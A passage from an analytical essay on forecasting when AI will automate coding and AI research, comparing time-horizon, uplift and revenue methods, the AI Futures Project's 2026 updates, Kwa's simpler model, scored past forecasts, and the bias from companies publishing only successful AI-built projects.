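
The forecast depends even more on whether horizons grow superexponentially. Suppose the first of the 11 doublings takes four months, starting in February 2026:

| Each doubling compared with the last | Time for 11 doublings | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter | 27 months | May 2028 |
| The same | 44 months | October 2029 |
| 10% longer | 74 months | April 2032 |

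The group's model has a parameter for this. Thomas Kwa points out in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) that changing it alone could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He doubts that anyone can estimate the parameter well, because the time horizon is too poorly defined.

People disagree about the parameter partly because they disagree about how skill grows. A commenter on Todd's post has moved away from Greenblatt's view that an agent able to correct its own mistakes can handle ever longer jobs. A junior developer who can deliver a large feature in a few weeks can't necessarily guide a million-line project over several years, as a senior developer can.

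Greenblatt takes the builds as a sign that horizons on easily checked software are already growing superexponentially. To use this in the model, a forecaster would have to assume that horizons on METR's tasks will follow the same pattern.

### Dating the Automated Coder from uplift

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged both weaknesses in August. They don't know what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, so they added two other ways to estimate the requirement, coding uplift and company revenue. They give uplift the most weight.

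Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the forecasters track uplift minus 1, which measures the gain. They assume that the gain doubles at regular intervals:

months to go = doubling time × log2((target − 1) / (current − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a target uplift of 20. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028 if the count starts in August 2026.

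| Current uplift | Doubling time | Months to go | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| 4 | 3.5 months | 9 | May 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 33 | May 2029 |

The third row uses the uplift Anthropic's staff reported and the doubling time the forecasters derived from staff surveys. The last row uses the top of the range METR measured among open-source developers, which METR considers too low. The gain in the third row is 15 times as large as in the last, but all the dates fall within two years of one another because halving the current gain adds only one doubling time to the wait.

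Kokotajlo's target is also a guess. The group's full model has a median of 32, but he set his target lower because the model leaves out wasteful uses of agents, such as having many attempt the same job. A target of 32 would add less than four months.

The doubling time matters more, since each month added to it lengthens the wait by about four months. In surveys at Anthropic, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The gain, meaning uplift minus 1, grew twelvefold from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview, the model covered by the last survey, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the gain was growing more slowly.

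Staff probably overstate their uplift, but overstating it by a constant proportion wouldn't change the doubling time. If the true gain were always a third of what they report, it would still have grown twelvefold. The doubling time would be wrong if people exaggerated more as they became more enthusiastic.

### What a build could add to the uplift calculation

Repeating a build with successive models could help estimate the doubling time. If a company had each new model write the same compiler and recorded how many hours people spent on it, the record would show how fast the need for human work was falling on that kind of task. Carlini gave successive Claude models the same task but did not publish the hours people spent.

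One build on its own hardly affects the estimate of current uplift. By Sumner's estimate, the Bun port replaced about 750 working days of engineers' time with 11, a speedup of nearly 70 on one project. Uplift is an average over all of a company's coding. If projects like this made up 5% of the coding and AI gave no help with the rest, uplift would be only:

1 / (0.95 + 0.05 / 70) ≈ 1.05

If they made up 30%, it would be 1.4. A forecaster would learn more from finding out how much of a company's work resembles the port than from another port that finished twice as fast.

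Builds don't show how high the target should be either, because it depends on the remaining coding that people still do better.

### Revenue, and why the methods agree

The third method is based on revenue. In the group's data, a leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters extrapolate this relation to estimate a company's revenue when it reaches the Automated Coder milestone. They assume that revenue now grows five- to sevenfold a year, somewhat slower than in the past. For example, if the leading company earned $65 billion a year and the milestone corresponded to $1 trillion, sixfold annual growth would bring the company to the milestone in about 18 months.

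Revenue is hard to fake, but it also depends on prices and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers. A build affects revenue only if the build or the resulting product leads people to pay for more AI.

With Kokotajlo's estimates, all three methods give similar dates, which made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because he chose the inputs for all three methods, and all three rely on the same projection of effective compute. Lifland and colleagues admit that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, though they tried to choose them before looking at the results.

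| Forecaster | Median before April | Median in April | Median in August | 10th to 90th percentile in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid 2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid 2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |
| Halstead | – | – | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |

The August dates include manual adjustments. Kokotajlo moved the model's date one month earlier. Lifland moved his later because the model might contain unknown mistakes and a shortage of training data might slow progress. Brendan Halstead got a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from the model, but he thought that was overconfident and cut it to 60%.

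### Kwa's simpler model

The AI Futures Project's model had 33 parameters when Kwa examined it. Kwa's own has eight and doesn't use time horizons.

If AI can do a share f of AI research and development work, people spend all their time on the rest, so the same number of people get 1 / (1 − f) times as much done. That is twice as much at f = 50% and 100 times as much at 99%. As effective compute grows, f rises along an S-shaped curve. More automation speeds up the search for better algorithms, which raise effective compute further, although each improvement is harder to find than the last.

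Kwa made the cautious assumptions that AI never fully automates the work and that nothing grows superexponentially unless its inputs do. The median simulation still passes 99% automation in 2032. Kwa writes that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down.

The two models are more alike than their dates suggest. In Kwa's model, the gain from AI is 1 / (1 − f) − 1, or f / (1 − f). On Kwa's curve, this gain grows by the same factor each time effective compute doubles. So if effective compute grows at a steady rate, the gain has a constant doubling time, as in the uplift calculation.

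Kwa assumes that in January 2026 algorithms were improving fivefold a year and computing power was growing 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. Kwa's range for how fast automation responds to effective compute implies that the gain doubles every 5 to 14 months. Kokotajlo's doubling time of 5 months is at the fast end.

Kwa's milestone is also more demanding, because it covers research as well as coding and requires an uplift of 100 rather than 20. Going from 20 to 100 takes another 2.4 doublings, or nearly two years if each takes nine months. Disagreement therefore doesn't explain the whole difference between "2028" in one forecast and "2032" in the other.

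Builds could help estimate how quickly better AI leads to more automation, the parameter that matters most to both forecasting models. Kwa suggests having older AI models attempt the jobs that people now give to newer ones. A company could do this with a build, but it would also have to include jobs that are hard to check. Otherwise it would measure only how quickly the easiest work is being automated.

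### The November update

The 2027 date that Lifland and colleagues gave in November is for a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. A company reaches it when it would rather have only AIs doing its research than the best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of reaching this milestone before 2029.

They derived dates in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
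|---|---|
| Extrapolating research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating the uplift that staff report | Mid 2028 |
| Extrapolating Anthropic's index of how much work AI leads | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolating the uplift gained per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving AI | Sometime in 2027 |
| The full model, keeping only simulations that match METR's findings | February 2027 |

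None of these forecasts uses a build as an input. The change came mainly from METR's report on Anthropic, which the forecasters interpreted as showing a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI.

The last row should be read with caution because the forecasters discarded every simulation without so large a speedup by November, in effect treating METR's estimate as certain. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given such a speedup less than a 4% chance. METR itself would not have been surprised if Anthropic's overall pace had risen only 1.3-fold.

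Suppose the model was right that a speedup of 1.7 had a 4% chance. Suppose also that METR would report such a speedup 80% of the time if it was real, and 10% of the time if it wasn't. Given the report, the chance that it was real would be 0.032 / (0.032 + 0.096), or 25%. A forecaster who is much more confident than this must think METR is unlikely to be wrong or that the 4% was far too low. Lifland and colleagues suspect the model, but they looked for the mistake and reached no strong conclusion. If they don't know what is wrong with it, the dates from its remaining simulations deserve less trust too.

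The date moves later if the simulations must also show a speedup of only 1.2 in May, because that condition rules out many of the histories in which AI's contribution was growing fastest.

Others read the same report differently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Tadepalli does not expect superintelligence in 2027 and doubts the uplift figures. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use current AI instead of GPT-5.2, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its headcount. Tadepalli calculates from this that AI makes researchers only about 1.3 times as fast.

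Tadepalli also objects that even if AI takes over AI research, it might still need data from other fields before it could outperform experts in them. No measurement at Anthropic can test this. The forecasters' 35% to 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 depends on AI moving quickly from automating AI research to outperforming experts in other fields.

### Forecasts that came due

None of the dates for full automation has arrived yet, but forecasters have also predicted nearer events.

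Willison had predicted an AI-built browser by 2029. He correctly expected agents to succeed because browsers come with large conformance suites, collections of tests that show whether a browser follows the web's standards. When Cursor announced its browser days later, Willison built it on his own computer and found that pages were readable, despite a garbled tab name and a huge plus sign floating near Google's search button. He wrote that this was more or less the quality he'd had in mind, and that he might have been off by three years.

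Cotra's forecast became outdated almost as fast. On 14 January 2026, she predicted that the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a middle range of 15 to 40. In February, Opus 4.6 raised the record from about 5 hours to about 12, so the horizon needed to double only once more in the remaining ten months to reach her forecast. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published on 5 March, Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours.

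Unlike the AI Futures Project, Cotra cites builds directly, naming the browser, the C compiler and a port of a large game. She says agents did better on them than most people expected and better than a naive reading of the agents' time horizons would suggest. But the benchmark results alone would have made her original forecast look too low.

The most detailed predictions are in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of how AI might develop from 2025 on, in which the automation of coding leads to superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's numbers with what had happened and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August, with more data, the estimate was 70% to 90%. Kokotajlo calculated that an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress ran at 75%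 of the predicted pace, and in early 2028 if it ran at 60%.

The grade depends on how one averages the predictions. In February, grouping them into categories gave 58% to 66%, while taking them one by one gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Individual measures also differ widely. In the scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion a year at that time. The speedup of AI research was far behind the scenario in the August grading, but by November Lifland and colleagues judged it five months ahead. AI became more useful in those three months, but much of the reversal is probably because people outside the companies had known so little about the speedup.

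When the forecasters published the scenario, they considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later. A pace below 100% therefore also doesn't show that they had expected everything too soon.

### Who was wrong, and in which direction

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (October 2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including some of his own. He concluded that superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Developments that the leaders expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

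Other forecasts had more mixed results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median survey forecasts were close to the results on most benchmarks and far too low on only one, the hacking test Cybench. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research in August 2025, described an overestimate. He had seen fairly strong arguments that progress in 2025 would be very fast, perhaps reaching a 50% horizon of 8 hours by that month, more than three times what GPT-5 reached.

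| What people predicted | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 (Epoch AI's survey) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench score at the end of 2025 (Epoch AI's survey) | 62% | 82% |
| 50% time horizon by August 2025 (Greenblatt's fast case) | 8 hours | About 2 hours |
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September |
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 (most forecasters on Todd's panel) | 3 hours | Reached in April |
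| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual revenue at the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| First solution by AI of a famous open problem in mathematics (AI researchers, December 2024) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue at leading companies by the end of 2026 looks too high. Like most forecasters, he correctly predicted that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or economic output.

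He attributes most of his errors to not knowing, in early 2025, whether the faster AI progress that began in 2024 would last. He often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. *METR Time Horizons* similarly predicted in early 2026 that growth in time horizons would slow during 2026 and 2027, because companies could not keep expanding reinforcement learning so quickly. METR's tasks soon became too easy to show clearly whether that growth had slowed, but Anthropic's models improved faster in 2026 than they had before.

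### What the errors justify

Many past forecasts gave dates that were too late, but there are good reasons to move today's forecasts earlier only to a limited extent.

The forecasters' errors are not independent. If a hundred people assume that a trend will slow down and it doesn't, they are all wrong for the same reason. Someone who has already adopted the faster trend, as Kokotajlo did when he cut the doubling time to 4 months, has corrected for that mistake. Moving the date again because past forecasts were wrong would count the same correction twice.

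Forecasters may still have been too slow to change their minds. A forecaster who expects to move a date earlier should do so immediately. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates earlier in April, August and November. Three moves in the same direction would happen a quarter of the time by chance, so this is only weak evidence of bias. Mowshowitz argues that in November people were largely making changes they should have made months before. Tadepalli calls the revisions suspiciously asymmetric and points to evidence for slower automation. Google DeepMind caught up with its rivals in 2026, which would be surprising if having the best internal models gave a company a decisive lead in research.

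Most of the scored forecasts also concern benchmarks and revenue. A forecaster can be right about every benchmark and still be wrong about how much work AI with a given score will automate. Kwa would like to test the simpler model against earlier years but doubts this is feasible, because AI did so little AI research before 2025. The models that produce dates for automation therefore have almost no track record. Cotra's January forecast gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. If it doesn't happen, we will learn very little about her judgement, because she gave that outcome a 90% chance.

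Past success at predicting capabilities may also matter less now. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, observes that forecasters who did well on technical progress did worse on politics and culture, which increasingly affect what happens with AI. The AI Futures Project avoids part of this problem by forecasting what would happen if companies went as fast as the technology allowed. But companies may go slower, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, urges them to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. If they paused, the Automated Coder would arrive later than forecast, and nobody could tell whether the original forecast had been right.

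### Failed builds

Companies seldom publish failed builds, which limits how much a forecaster should learn from the successful ones.

Suppose companies attempt 20 large builds and announce only those that work. If agents succeed 5% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 64%. If they succeed half the time, at least one success is almost certain. A published success is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely at the higher success rate as at the lower one. If a company had instead announced a single build in advance and promised to report the result, a success would have been ten times as likely at the higher rate.

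Several successes are stronger evidence than one, but only if we know roughly how many attempts there were. With a 5% success rate, there is less than a 2% chance of four or more successes in 20 attempts, but we would expect ten successes in 200. Nobody has published a count of attempts. Willison knew of another AI-built browser from the same fortnight as Cursor's, which suggests that the well-known builds are a small part of the total.

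One working compiler proves that agents can write a compiler, however many attempts failed. But it doesn't show how often they would succeed at the next job, and a company could do without its engineers only if agents succeeded reliably.

Selective publication also means that forecasters hear about builds that work sooner than they expected, but seldom about builds that fail when they expected them to work. A forecaster who moves a date earlier after each impressive announcement, but never later after a month without one, will end up with a date that is too early, even if every announcement is true. Companies could easily fix this by listing each build before it starts, along with the model, the budget and the test for success, and then reporting every result.
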